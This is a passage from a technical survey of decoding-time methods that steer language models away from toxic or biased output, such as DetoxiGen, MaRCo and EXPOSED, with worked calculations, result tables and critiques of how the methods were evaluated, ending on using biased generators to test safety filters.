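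Their method, DetoxiGen, runs the same network twice for each token. One run reads the ordinary prompt and gives the base model's probabilities, $P$. The other reads the virtual tokens first and gives the toxic probabilities, $P_{\text{toxic}}$. The program combines them as

$$\tilde{P} = P + \alpha\,(P - P_{\text{toxic}})$$

This formula adds and subtracts probabilities, which Niu and colleagues found worked better in early trials than adding and subtracting logits, as DExperts does. The result can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so the program sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1, then rescales everything to add up to 1. As in DExperts, it first applies nucleus sampling to the base model.

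They chose an α of 5. In the three-token example, using the anti-expert's probabilities as $P_{\text{toxic}}$, the calculation is

| Next token | $P$ | $P_{\text{toxic}}$ | Result of the formula | After clipping | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| his | 0.42 | 0.23 | 1.38 | 1 | 0.81 |
| her | 0.42 | 0.63 | −0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

DetoxiGen removes "her", which DExperts only made rare. Its formula gives zero or less whenever $P_{\text{toxic}}$ is at least $(1+\alpha)/\alpha$ times $P$. With α at 5, that threshold is 1.2, so DetoxiGen bans any token that the toxic prompt makes at least 20 percent more probable. At this setting, the formula can raise a token's probability at most sixfold before rescaling, however small $P_{\text{toxic}}$ is, whereas DExperts has no such limit.

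On GPT-2 Large, DetoxiGen had a toxicity probability of 0.115 and a perplexity of 27.5. The same table lists 0.128 and 32.4 for DExperts, and 0.520 and 25.5 for the unsteered model. The figures for the older methods are identical to those Liu and colleagues published in 2021. When Niu and colleagues scored unsteered GPT-2 Large themselves, on 1,000 validation prompts, its toxicity probability was 0.400. Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective probably explains much of the difference. DetoxiGen's reduction from about 0.40 to 0.115 is still large, but its lead of 0.013 over DExperts means little because the DExperts score is three years older.

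Perplexity doesn't depend on Perspective, so DetoxiGen's advantage in fluency is better supported. However, DetoxiGen's reported scores for the 10,000 test prompts match those for the 1,000 validation prompts to the last digit, so it's unclear which set they describe. Niu and colleagues also used no human raters.

### Does the biased model have to match the base model in size?

Sharing one network saves memory, but a small anti-expert would need less compute. Niu and colleagues therefore trained virtual tokens for four sizes of GPT-2 and tried every combination. Each cell of the table gives the toxicity probability, followed by the perplexity.

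| Base model | No anti-expert | Small anti-expert | Medium anti-expert | Large anti-expert | XL anti-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.413 / 49.9 | 0.119 / 60.5 | 0.161 / 76.8 | 0.183 / 82.9 | 0.195 / 91.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.413 / 36.9 | 0.195 / 38.4 | 0.149 / 39.7 | 0.182 / 51.0 | 0.201 / 58.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.400 / 25.1 | 0.215 / 25.8 | 0.197 / 27.6 | 0.115 / 27.5 | 0.175 / 37.1 |
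| GPT-2 XL | 0.432 / 18.2 | 0.230 / 18.5 | 0.202 / 18.8 | 0.177 / 19.8 | 0.124 / 19.8 |

In every row, toxicity is lowest when the base model and the anti-expert are the same network. For GPT-2 Large, switching to the small anti-expert nearly doubles the toxicity probability, from 0.115 to 0.215. In DExperts, the small pair of models did slightly better than the large pair on the same base model.

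The small anti-expert works very well on GPT-2 Small, so it must have learned what toxic text looks like. A likelier explanation is that the two methods subtract different things. In DExperts, the expert and the anti-expert are always the same size, so the weaknesses of a small model appear in both and cancel. DetoxiGen has no expert and subtracts the anti-expert's predictions from the base model's. If those two models differ in size, the result reflects the difference between a small model and a large one as well as the difference between toxic and ordinary text.

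*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which gave the general technique its name, contrasts a large model with a small one from the same family and uses no toxic model. It chooses tokens by how much more probable the large model (13 billion weights) makes them than the small one (125 million) does. Small models are more prone to dull and repetitive text, so subtracting their predictions favors what only the large model has learned. A plausibility constraint limits the choice to tokens to which the large model already assigns high probability, for the same reason that DExperts discards unlikely tokens first. The method needs no training. In automatic and human evaluations on encyclopedia, news and story text, it beat four other ways of choosing tokens, including nucleus sampling.

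If the same effect occurs in DetoxiGen, a small anti-expert should leave the text fluent but reduce toxicity less, and the table shows both results. For every base model, perplexity was lowest when GPT-2 Small was the anti-expert. Steering GPT-2 Small with GPT-2 XL raised perplexity from 50 to 91, because the program was then subtracting the predictions of a more fluent model. The measure exaggerates this rise because GPT-2 XL is also the model used to compute perplexity.

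Niu and colleagues offer a related explanation, that predictions from the same network are more compatible. They also say that a shared network gives the best perplexity, but their figures contradict this for three of the four GPT-2 models. The 20 percent limit probably makes a mismatch worse, because models of different sizes often differ by that much on harmless words, and the program would ban those words too.

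Training a second set of virtual tokens on non-toxic comments would test the explanation. If a small pair then steered GPT-2 Large as well as a large pair did, the missing expert would be the cause.

The advantage of a shared network also shrank in larger models. For Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, an anti-expert of the same size and one with 7 billion weights both reduced the toxicity probability from 0.276 to 0.157. The average maximum toxicity was still slightly lower with the shared network (0.277, against 0.295 with the smaller anti-expert). A developer with a very large base model would therefore lose little toxicity reduction by using an anti-expert a tenth of its size.

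### Opposed prompts for models that answer requests

GPT-2 and the untuned Llama 2 models continue whatever text they are given, but an instruction-trained model answers requests, so the main danger is that it helps someone who asks for something harmful. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts virtual tokens to this problem. Its method, Adversarial Contrastive Decoding, trains one set of tokens to make the model refuse harmful requests and another to make it comply with any request.

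They needed very little data. ChatGPT wrote 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests. A version of Llama 2 that someone had instruction-trained without safety examples then answered each request three times, under a safe prompt, a harmful prompt and no prompt. This gave 600 pairs of requests and replies. Both sets of virtual tokens start as handwritten system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's request. Training then adjusts their vectors:

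- The safe prompt learns to make refusals of harmful requests more probable and helpful replies to them less probable.
- The adversarial prompt learns the reverse.
- Both learn to keep answering harmless requests, so that the difference between them is confined to harmful ones.

Training takes a few minutes per model on a graphics processor. The method still relied on a model without safety training, but only to write examples.

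When the model answers a request, the network runs twice for each token, once under each prompt, and the program computes

$$\tilde{z} = z_{\text{safe}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{adversarial}}$$

Zhang and colleagues recommend an α of 0.4 or 0.5. When the two prompts produce the same logits, an α of 0.5 halves the gaps between different tokens' logits. A token that was 7.4 times as probable as another becomes 2.7 times as probable, which makes random sampling more erratic. Always choosing the most probable token avoids this problem because halving the gaps doesn't change the tokens' ranking.

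They tested seven models on five collections of harmful requests (AdvBench, Malicious Instruct, HarmfulQA, DangerousQA and Beaver Test), with 100 requests from each. The table shows the average percentage of harmless replies. The middle column shows an earlier method, Instructive Decoding, which uses a handwritten harmful prompt instead of the trained one.

| Model | Safe prompt, no contrast | Handwritten opposite prompts | Trained opposite prompts |
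|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 uncensored, 7B | 50.4 | 84.4 | 92.2 |
| Llama 3 uncensored, 8B | 72.0 | 85.6 | 98.6 |
| Bloom, 7B | 41.6 | 56.2 | 75.6 |
| Guanaco, 7B | 72.6 | 83.0 | 92.2 |
| Guanaco, 13B | 78.6 | 88.6 | 94.0 |
| Vicuna, 13B | 92.2 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| Mistral Instruct, 7B | 92.4 | 96.0 | 97.2 |
| Average | 71.4 | 84.4 | 92.4 |

The gains are largest in models with little or no safety training. Llama 2 Chat and Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had trained to refuse, already gave harmless replies to at least 98 percent of the requests, so these tests can't show whether the method would improve a well-trained model.

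The handwritten harmful prompt was unnecessary. Subtracting the model's predictions with no system prompt gave an average of 85.4 percent, slightly better than subtracting its predictions with the harmful prompt. Training the two prompts made the contrast stronger.

A further experiment removed one trained prompt at a time. On the uncensored Llama 2 model, subtracting the predictions made with the adversarial prompt from those made with no prompt gave harmless replies to only 15 to 19 percent of requests, depending on the collection. Subtracting the unprompted predictions from those made with the safe prompt gave 68 to 92 percent, and using both trained prompts gave 93 to 96 percent.

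This result seems to contradict DExperts, where the anti-expert alone accounted for most of the reduction in toxicity. The difference probably lies in the base models. GPT-2 usually writes harmless text, so its predictions differ clearly from an anti-expert's. An uncensored model and its adversarial version both comply with harmful requests, so subtracting one's predictions from the other's leaves little. Refusals, like positive film reviews, are also a specific kind of text, and making the alternatives less likely is not enough to produce them.

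Zhang and colleagues checked three of the seven models for side effects, using 100 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The two uncensored Llama models did as well as before or slightly better. Guanaco's replies beat those of an older OpenAI model 85 percent of the time, down from 92 percent, and its share of truthful answers fell from 47 to 45 percent. With only 100 items per test, changes of that size could be due to chance. Neither test set targets harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, which an overcautious model would be most likely to refuse.

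### An instruction in plain words

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, had already shown how to produce the unwanted predictions with no training at all. They put a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat" in front of the prompt, which makes threatening continuations more probable. The program runs the network once with the sentence and once without it, and takes the difference for each token $w$:

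$$\Delta(w) = P(w \mid \text{prompt}) - P(w \mid \text{sentence and prompt})$$

The difference is negative for words that the sentence makes more probable. The program multiplies the probability of each of those words by a number between 0 and 1, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. In the simplest version the number is 0. If the anti-expert's probabilities in the three-token example came from such a sentence, this version would remove "her" and give "his" 0.73 and "the" 0.27. Self-debiasing keeps the base model's ratio between the probabilities of "his" and "the", whereas DetoxiGen, which also removes "her", raises "his" relative to "the".

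The simple version is also stricter than DetoxiGen because it bans a word for any increase in probability, however small. Schick and colleagues point out that perplexity cannot be computed when a probability is exactly zero, which is one reason to use a gentler multiplier.

A developer can change the unwanted quality by changing a few words, but the method works only if the model has learned what those words mean. To test this, Schick and colleagues showed models 20,000 texts for each of six qualities, including threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity, asked whether each text had the quality, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. GPT-2 XL agreed with Perspective's labels 73 percent of the time on average, and T5 with 11 billion weights agreed 87 percent of the time. The texts for each quality were the 10,000 that Perspective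 had scored highest and the 10,000 it had scored lowest, so borderline cases would be harder.

The wording mattered more in small models, which were again no better than chance when the question asked only about "toxic language" without explaining it. In DExperts, by contrast, small models steered as well as large ones. A few hundred examples can train a small model to imitate insults, but a one-line description helps only if the model can already follow it.

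In *STEER-Away*, a small student project at Delft University of Technology, Trache (2026) inferred which of six kinds of toxic language each user disliked most, then steered Llama 3.1 8B with the DExperts formula and a matching pair of handwritten prompts, one respectful and one hostile. The strongest setting moved the replies' toxicity scores about 13 percent closer to those of replies the users had accepted, but weak steering moved them further away. The study scored replies to 240 prompts per run automatically, without human judges.

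### Contrasting the layers of one network

All these methods need an extra network run for each token. In *DSCD*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried instead to find the unwanted predictions within the base model's ordinary run. A language model passes text through a stack of layers (32 in the smaller Llama 2 models), and normally only the last layer's output is converted into logits. Applying the same conversion to any earlier layer's output gives a rough prediction of the next token.

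DSCD contrasts the last layer with a combination of three others. The "toxic" layer is the one whose internal numbers differ most between a safe and an unsafe reply. The "safety" layer is the one whose predictions differ most from those of the toxic layer, and the "hallucination" layer is the one whose predictions differ most from those of the last layer. With $q$ for the probabilities read from each layer, the program computes

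$$q_{\text{unwanted}} = q_{\text{hallucination}} - q_{\text{safety}} + q_{\text{toxic}}$$

and scores each plausible token by $\log(q_{\text{last}} / q_{\text{unwanted}})$. The combination can be zero or negative, and the logarithm is then undefined, so a working program needs some further rule for those tokens.

The method has two modes. The slower one finds the toxic layer separately for each request, after generating a safe and an unsafe reply. The faster one always uses the layer that came up most often in earlier trials, such as layer 28 in Llama 2 Chat, so it needs only one run of the network per token, plus reading out a few extra layers.

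The gains were modest. On SafeEdit, a collection of requests designed to get around safety training, the slower mode raised the average share of safe replies from Llama 2 Chat from 57.5 to 65.9 percent, according to a trained classifier. Dong and colleagues suspected that this classifier mostly reacted to particular words. When GPT-4o, a much more capable model, judged the replies, the share rose only from 42.9 to 45.7 percent. DSCD caused few additional refusals of harmless requests. Llama 2 Chat answered 92 percent of AlpacaEval requests with DSCD, compared with 94 percent without it and 78 percent with SafeDecoding, another steering method.

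There is little evidence that the "toxic" layer holds anything specifically toxic. Nobody trained it to be toxic, and the test simply selects the layer where two replies differ most. The internal numbers of such networks tend to grow from layer to layer, so the largest difference may fall in a late layer for any two texts. Dong and colleagues also ran the formula with the signs reversed, which should have made the model much less safe if these layers carried an unwanted voice. But the average share of replies that the classifier rated safe fell only from 57.5% to 56.5%.

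## Can the disagreement between two models locate offensive or biased wording?

Comparing a toxic model with a non-toxic one can also point to suspect words in an existing sentence, even when none of them is a slur. For example, "cotton" is not on any list of banned words, but a joke about having no time to pick cotton can be a taunt about slavery.

Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo*, turned this idea into a program that rewrites offensive sentences. MaRCo changed the ending of the cotton joke to "pick all that up", while two older programs kept the word "cotton". One of them, CondBERT, looks for toxic words with a simple classifier that gives each word the same weight in every context. According to *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024), CondBERT and MaRCo both belong to a family of methods that mask parts of a sentence and fill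 them in again, and these methods differ mainly in how they choose the parts and which model fills them in.

### How MaRCo finds suspect positions

MaRCo uses BART, a model with 139 million weights that learned to restore damaged text, so it can use the words on both sides of a gap. Hallinan and colleagues trained one copy, the expert, on a million non-toxic comments from the Jigsaw data and another, the anti-expert, on 100,000 toxic ones.

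The program hides one token at a time, and both models predict what belongs in the gap. It then measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

$$d_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\left(P^{+}(v)-P^{-}(v)\right)\ln\frac{P^{+}(v)}{P^{-}(v)}$$

Here $P^{+}$ comes from the expert and $P^{-}$ from the anti-expert, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The distance is zero if the models agree completely. A token adds a lot to the distance only if the two models give it very different probabilities.

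One of the test sentences was "Your brother is such a girl!" Suppose that for the hidden word "girl" the expert gives "guy" a probability of 0.7, "girl" 0.2 and "jerk" 0.1, while the anti-expert gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The distance is then 0.66. With invented distances for the other positions, the calculation continues like this:

| Hidden token | Distance | Distance divided by the average (0.20) | Masked? |
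|---|---|---|---|
| Your | 0.10 | 0.50 | no |
| brother | 0.30 | 1.50 | yes |
| is | 0.05 | 0.25 | no |
| such | 0.10 | 0.50 | no |
| a | 0.05 | 0.25 | no |
| girl | 0.66 | 3.30 | yes |
| ! | 0.14 | 0.70 | no |

MaRCo masks every token whose distance is more than 1.2 times the average for the sentence, which here means "brother" and "girl".

The distance does not depend on the word that was in the gap. In the example, "girl" contributes only 0.02 of the 0.66, and nearly all the rest comes from "guy" and "jerk". If the sentence ended in "prince", both models would receive the same input and the distance would not change. The threshold is also relative, so MaRCo will mask something in most harmless sentences too. A mask marks a place where the two models would write different things, and whether the word there is a problem has to be determined in the next step.

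### How the three models choose a replacement

The program writes the whole sentence again, token by token. The base model, an ordinary BART, reads the original sentence and tends to copy it. The expert and the anti-expert read the masked version. A variant of the DExperts formula, with a separate weight for each of the two, combines the logits:

$$\tilde{P} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(z + \alpha_1 z^{+} - \alpha_2 z^{-}\right)$$

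If the expert and the anti-expert don't differ enough at a masked position to change the base model's choice, the original word returns, as "brother" did. If the anti-expert favors the base model's choice and the expert does not, a different word replaces it. BART can also fill one gap with several tokens. MaRCo's rewrite was "Your brother is such a great guy!"

That sentence is harmless, but it turns a taunt into a compliment. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that toxic and non-toxic meaning are hard to separate. Here the taunt was the whole message, so a rewrite had little non-toxic meaning to preserve.

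They set $\alpha_1$ to 1.5 and $\alpha_2$ to between 4.25 and 5, depending on the data. With these weights, three identical sets of logits would combine into a negative multiple of themselves, and the least likely token would score highest. A working program therefore needs another rule, such as DExperts' step of first discarding tokens that have low probability under the base model.

### Results for MaRCo

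The training comments were openly toxic, but Hallinan and colleagues chose test sentences that are mostly subtler. They used 298 quotations from Microaggressions.com, a blog where people post biased remarks they have encountered, and 114 offensive posts from a Reddit forum on the same subject. The third set, DynaHate, has 2,011 hateful sentences that people wrote to evade a classifier. Each cell of the table gives the average Perspective score, the similarity to the original sentence and the perplexity.

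| Version | Microaggressions.com | Reddit forum | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.272 / – / 70 | 0.344 / – / 89 | 0.578 / – / 220 |
| CondBERT | 0.148 / 0.964 / 89 | 0.190 / 0.961 / 131 | 0.293 / 0.950 / 200 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.172 / 0.929 / 121 | 0.192 / 0.923 / 100 | 0.323 / 0.912 / 240 |
| MaRCo | 0.141 / 0.954 / 39 | 0.186 / 0.946 / 49 | 0.277 / 0.936 / 129 |

MaRCo and CondBERT both roughly halved the toxicity scores, and their results differed by at most 0.016. MaRCo's clearest advantage is in fluency. The similarity measure, BERTScore, compares a language model's internal vectors for the original and rewritten sentences, so a program that leaves an insult unchanged receives the maximum score for it.

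The human ratings differ more clearly between the methods. Three workers judged each pair of rewrites, for 150 sentences from each collection. They rated MaRCo's version less toxic than CondBERT's 2.2 times as often as the reverse, and the ratio against ParaGeDi was 1.9. MaRCo's lead was larger on the two microaggression collections than on DynaHate. This is the best evidence that a model trained on open insults can help find veiled ones. Perspective's scores don't show the same pattern, but Perspective often misses insults that contain no toxic words.

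The comparison favored MaRCo in some ways. Hallinan and colleagues tried up to 648 combinations of settings for MaRCo on separate validation data, compared with two settings for CondBERT, and they ran ParaGeDi without the step that generates several rewrites and picks the best. They also did not ask the workers whether a rewrite kept the original meaning.

### Biased and anti-biased models for stereotypes

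A model can express a stereotype in harmless words, for example by nearly always predicting "nurse" for women and "doctor" for men. Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, address this with the DExperts formula, $\mathrm{softmax}(z + \alpha(z^{+} - z^{-}))$, with α = 1. The anti-expert and expert are copies of the same small model, with the anti-expert trained on stereotyped sentences and the expert on sentences that reverse the stereotypes.

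The sentences come from RedditBias, a collection of biased remarks by Reddit users. Tong and colleagues made the reversed versions by giving one group the attributes associated with another. The training sets contain only 505 stereotyped and 505 reversed sentences for gender, 507 and 506 for race, and 947 and 982 for religion. Training took about five minutes. Some swaps are clumsy, such as "the programming lady is probably cute and really nice," which was meant to counter stereotypes.

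They steered GPT-2 Medium with a pair of GPT-2 Small models, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights with a pair of 1-billion-weight models. They took four measurements of bias:

- The regard gap is the difference in how favorably the generated text portrays different groups, according to a classifier.
- The toxicity gap is the difference in toxicity between texts about different groups.
- The Hellinger distance compares the model's next-word probabilities in contexts that differ in the group they mention. Identical predictions give zero.
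- The stereotype score is the percentage of test sentences in which the model prefers a stereotyped word to an anti-stereotyped one, so 50 is ideal.

The last column of the table shows how often the model ranks either of those two words above an unrelated one, such as "fish" in a sentence about girls and boys. This is a rough check that the model still makes sense. Each cell gives the results before and after steering, and the first three measures are multiplied by 100.

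| Bias and model | Regard gap | Toxicity gap | Hellinger distance | Stereotype score | Sensible choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, GPT-2 | 1.97 → 1.47 | 0.23 → 0.18 | 13.5 → 13.0 | 65.6 → 63.1 | 93.6 → 92.4 |
| Gender, Llama | 1.56 → 1.07 | 0.15 → 0.24 | 19.4 → 25.8 | 67.3 → 62.4 | 94.9 → 92.8 |
| Race, GPT-2 | 2.05 → 1.84 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 8.7 → 9.6 | 61.4 → 50.1 | 92.4 → 90.8 |
| Race, Llama | 1.57 → 0.84 | 0.03 → 0.08 | 10.0 → 28.3 | 63.9 → 51.4 | 92.2 → 88.3 |
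| Religion, GPT-2 | 8.06 → 3.23 | 4.39 → 5.89 | 12.4 → 13.9 | 62.6 → 46.9 | 90.5 → 87.5 |
| Religion, Llama | 6.38 → 3.15 | 4.81 → 6.49 | 10.1 → 23.6 | 62.8 → 56.1 | 92.2 → 84.9 |

The regard gap and the stereotype score improved in all six rows, but the Hellinger distance got worse in five, and nearly tripled for race in Llama. Tong and colleagues suggest that one measure reflects average cases and the other the worst cases. Another possible reason is that the expert learned to link each group with the other group's stereotypes, so the steered model's next word may depend on the group more than before, but in the opposite direction. All the figures come from single runs, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

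Replacing the expert with the same small model without the extra training brought Llama's stereotype score for race to 48.2, but the share of sensible choices fell to 74 percent, compared with 88 percent with a trained expert. DExperts also wrote less fluently without its trained expert.

A later test by another group, reported in *BiasFilter* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), was less encouraging. They applied the method to four chat models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and used GPT-4 to score the output for bias from 0 to 99. Steering lowered the score in 28 of 32 comparisons, by about 1.5 points on average across all 32. But they built the expert and the anti-expert from Llama 3, and they don't explain how these could steer models with other vocabularies. On Llama 3, the only one of the four with a matching vocabulary, the average score was 16.8 both before and after steering.

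### Inspecting the shift in probabilities

The steered and unsteered probabilities are both available at every step, so a developer can subtract one from the other to see which words the steering favors. Tong and colleagues compared them for the prompt "The woman works in the hospital, she is a" and its male counterpart. Unsteered GPT-2 Small gave "nurse" about ten times the probability for the woman as for the man. Steering shifted the probabilities of "nurse" and "doctor" in the intended directions.

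The shifts in the probability of "nurse" did not balance. Ideally, the word would lose as much probability after one prompt as it gained after the other, because the aim is to break its link with gender without making the word itself more or less likely overall. Tong and colleagues suspect that the training pairs caused the imbalance. If the anti-expert is trained on "The woman works as a nurse" and the expert on "The woman works as a doctor", the difference between them lowers the probability of "nurse" in general.

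They then checked the gender sentences in StereoSet, the collection behind the stereotype score, and used the unrelated words as a control. On average, the combined probability of the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped words fell by 0.0036, while the balance between them shifted by only 0.0003 toward the anti-stereotyped word. The unrelated word's probability fell by about 0.001. So steering mostly made all three words less probable.

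Training on one kind of bias usually reduced the others too. For example, a pair trained on race also improved GPT-2 Small's stereotype scores for religion. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that fixing one bias does not worsen another. It may also mean the pair learned something broader than racial stereotypes, perhaps a friendlier tone, since one of the reversed sentences on race simply calls black people awesome.

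### EXPOSED, which flags tokens with a toxic model alone

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Expert-Guided Extinction of Toxic Tokens for Debiased Generation*, do without a non-toxic expert. They trained small models on four collections of hostile or biased posts, including some from a white supremacist forum. Confusingly, they call the result a "debiasing expert", although it does the job of an anti-expert. Their method, EXPOSED, compares its probability for each token with the base model's:

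$$\Delta(v) = P_{\text{toxic}}(v) - P(v)$$

If Δ is below −0.05, the token keeps its probability. Otherwise, the program multiplies the probability by $e^{-\lambda\Delta}$, where λ sets the strength and ranges from 50 to 150 in the main tests. Using the probabilities from the DExperts example and λ = 50, the results are

| Next token | $P$ | $P_{\text{toxic}}$ | Δ | Multiplier | Final probability |
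|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| his | 0.42 | 0.23 | −0.19 | 1 | 0.56 |
| her | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.00003 | 0.00 |
| the | 0.16 | 0.14 | −0.02 | 2.1 | 0.44 |

Each value in the last column is a product divided by the sum of the products. The published formula instead applies a softmax to the products, but over a full vocabulary that would make nearly all tokens about equally probable, so the program that produced the results presumably used a different formula.

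The rule removes "her", as intended, but it also boosts "the" and not "his", even though the toxic model disfavors "his" much more. This happens because only "the" has a Δ between −0.05 and zero. With λ at 100, "the" would overtake "his". Such boosts may be one reason fluency suffers at high settings.

Using a difference instead of a ratio also changes which words EXPOSED flags. At λ = 50, a word whose probability rises from 0.0001 under the base model to 0.01 under the toxic one loses only 39 percent of its probability, even though the toxic model makes it a hundred times as likely, while a word that rises from 0.30 to 0.40 loses more than 99 percent. The rule therefore acts mainly on words that are already common in the context, even if they are only slightly more typical of toxic text.

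On 1,199 difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, EXPOSED with λ at 50 lowered toxicity from 61 to 42 percent for GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion weights, and from 53 to 37 percent for Llama 2 with 7 billion. Perplexity rose by one to three points. With λ at 150, toxicity fell to 27 percent for GPT-Neo and 29 percent for Llama 2, but perplexity rose from 17.5 to 26 and from 19 to 33. DExperts lowered toxicity to 45 and 42 percent in the same test. Prompting the models to correct their own answers lowered it to 40 and 38 percent with almost no loss of fluency. This method needs no biased model, but it takes longer because the model has to write its answer more than once.

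Sun and colleagues also compared GPT-Neo's choice of pronoun for 60 occupations with the real share of women in each. EXPOSED reduced the correlation from 0.92 to 0.28 at λ = 50. However, choosing pronouns at random would give a correlation near zero, and they did not check whether the model's choices still made sense.

In one sample, the prompt is a news sentence about Donald Trump attacking football players, cut off in the middle of an insult at the word "sons". EXPOSED continued with "in arms and patriots", which avoided the insult but made the report false.

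### Topic, dialect and style

Differences between a model trained on toxic text (the anti-expert) and one trained on harmless text (the expert) reflect more than offensiveness. If toxic comments appear more often under articles about religion, the anti-expert will assign higher probabilities to the names of religions than the expert does. If annotators are more likely to label text in a certain dialect as toxic, the anti-expert will also assign higher probabilities to that dialect's everyday words. In these cases, the difference between the models marks a subject or a group of speakers rather than offensive wording.

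The studies vary widely in how well they control for differences between the two models other than bias or toxicity. Hallinan and colleagues started both models from the same BART and trained both on comments from the same archive. This largely removes differences in website and format, but they did not match the comments by topic or dialect. Tong and colleagues achieved a closer match by building reversed versions of the stereotyped sentences, and they used the unrelated words as a further check. Cheng and colleagues trained on more and less biased replies to the same prompts, so the subject is roughly the same on both sides. Sun and colleagues had no such control. For GPT-Neo, they used a toxic model with 124 million weights trained on social media posts, so it differs from the base model in size and style as well as toxicity. Training a second small model on harmless posts from the same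 sites would show how much of Δ comes from those differences.

None of these controls measures false alarms. MaRCo's three test collections contain only sentences that people had already identified as offensive, so they can't show how often it would damage a harmless one. MaRCo deleted the word "black" from a complaint about black neighbors, but the tests don't show whether it would also delete the word from a sentence about black composers. Hallinan and colleagues themselves warn that this kind of rewriting may erase the speech of marginalized groups. A fair test would count the words MaRCo changes in harmless sentences about these groups, including some written in the dialects they use.

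*XDetox* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) looks for toxic words with token-level explanations of toxicity instead of disagreement between models. Human raters found its rewrites more fluent and less toxic than those of earlier methods. XDetox also generates several rewrites and ranks them, so better detection may account for only part of the improvement.

### Asking a judge instead

A judging model can assess a word directly, without a biased model for comparison. In *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, Raheem (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score each proposed word from 0 to 1 for fairness and for fluency. GPT-4o-mini served as a process reward model, a judge that scores each step of a piece of work, in this case each word. In the most successful version, the judge explains what is wrong with a word, such as implying that surgeons are men, and the writing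 model tries again.

On 100 English sentences with one word missing, the method raised GPT-4o-mini's average fairness score from 0.522 to 0.916, and fluency also rose slightly. When the model wrote 20 words freely, fairness rose less, from 0.46 to about 0.65. The free-writing test needed little extra computation, with 1.08 runs of the writing model and 1.15 runs of the judge per word. Unlike DExperts, the method works through services that return only finished text.

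The scores are weak evidence, though, because GPT-4o-mini judged the text during writing, scored it afterward and, in these results, also wrote it. The program was improving the same score it reported. Raheem used no human raters, and the free-writing test had only ten prompts.

Which words a judge flags as biased also depends on the model used. To save computation, Raheem first asked each writing model, yes or no, whether its own next word could reinforce a stereotype. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 flagged 6.5 percent of its words, GPT-4o-mini flagged 13 percent, and Google's Gemma 3 flagged 95.5 percent.

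## How can a biased generator test a safety filter?

A safety filter can let a harmful text through, which is a false negative, or block a harmless one, which is a false positive, or false alarm. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. A filter that flagged nearly everything, as Gemma 3 did with its own words, would miss little but would be useless. A test therefore needs enough harmful and harmless texts to measure both errors. Harmful texts are harder to collect, but a biased generator can write them.

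### Why ordinary output is a weak test

Suppose a tester takes 1,000 texts from an ordinary language model, 1 percent of them are harmful, and the filter's true detection rate is 90 percent. The tester can estimate that rate only from the ten harmful texts. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the estimate and the true rate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

where $r$ is the true detection rate and $n$ is the number of harmful texts. With ten texts, it comes to about 9.5 percentage points. The same filter could easily catch eight of the ten in one test and all ten in the next. If half of the 1,000 texts are harmful, $n$ is 500 and the error falls to about 1.3 points. To get 500 harmful texts from the ordinary model, the tester would need people to read and label about 50,000.

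Real comments cause the same difficulty. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports these results for a toxicity classifier on 4,000 texts from the Civil Comments data:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 196 | 120 |
| Harmless comments | 118 | 3,566 |

The classifier was right 94 percent of the time, but a program that never flagged anything would have been right 92 percent of the time. The classifier missed 120 toxic comments, or 38 percent of them (standard error 2.7 points), and flagged 118 harmless ones, or 3.2 percent (standard error 0.3 points). *Beyond Accuracy* treats the similar counts as a sign that the classifier favors neither kind of error, although the rates are very different. Many of the missed comments were indirect or rhetorical, and the false alarms tended to be political or emotional.

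As with Perspective's scores, a flag is more likely to be correct when a larger share of the texts is harmful. About 62 percent of the flagged comments here were toxic. If half of all the comments had been toxic, that figure would have been 95 percent with the same detection and false-alarm rates. Those two rates don't depend on the share of harmful texts, as long as the kinds of harmful and harmless text stay the same.

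### From the generator's text to ordinary text

A biased generator usually differs from the ordinary model in the kind of harmful text it writes, as well as the amount. For example, it might write mostly slurs and threats, while the ordinary model's harmful text is mostly stereotypes.

| Kind of harmful text | Share from biased generator | Share from ordinary model | Filter's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
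| Slurs and threats | 80% | 30% | 95% |
| Stereotypes | 20% | 70% | 50% |

The filter catches 86 percent of the biased generator's harmful text but only 63.5 percent of the ordinary model's. Testing more text from the biased generator would only make the 86 percent estimate more precise.

If the tester can compute both generators' probabilities, reweighting can correct for the difference. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Each harmful text $x_i$ gets a weight, and the estimated detection rate is

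$$\hat{r} = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

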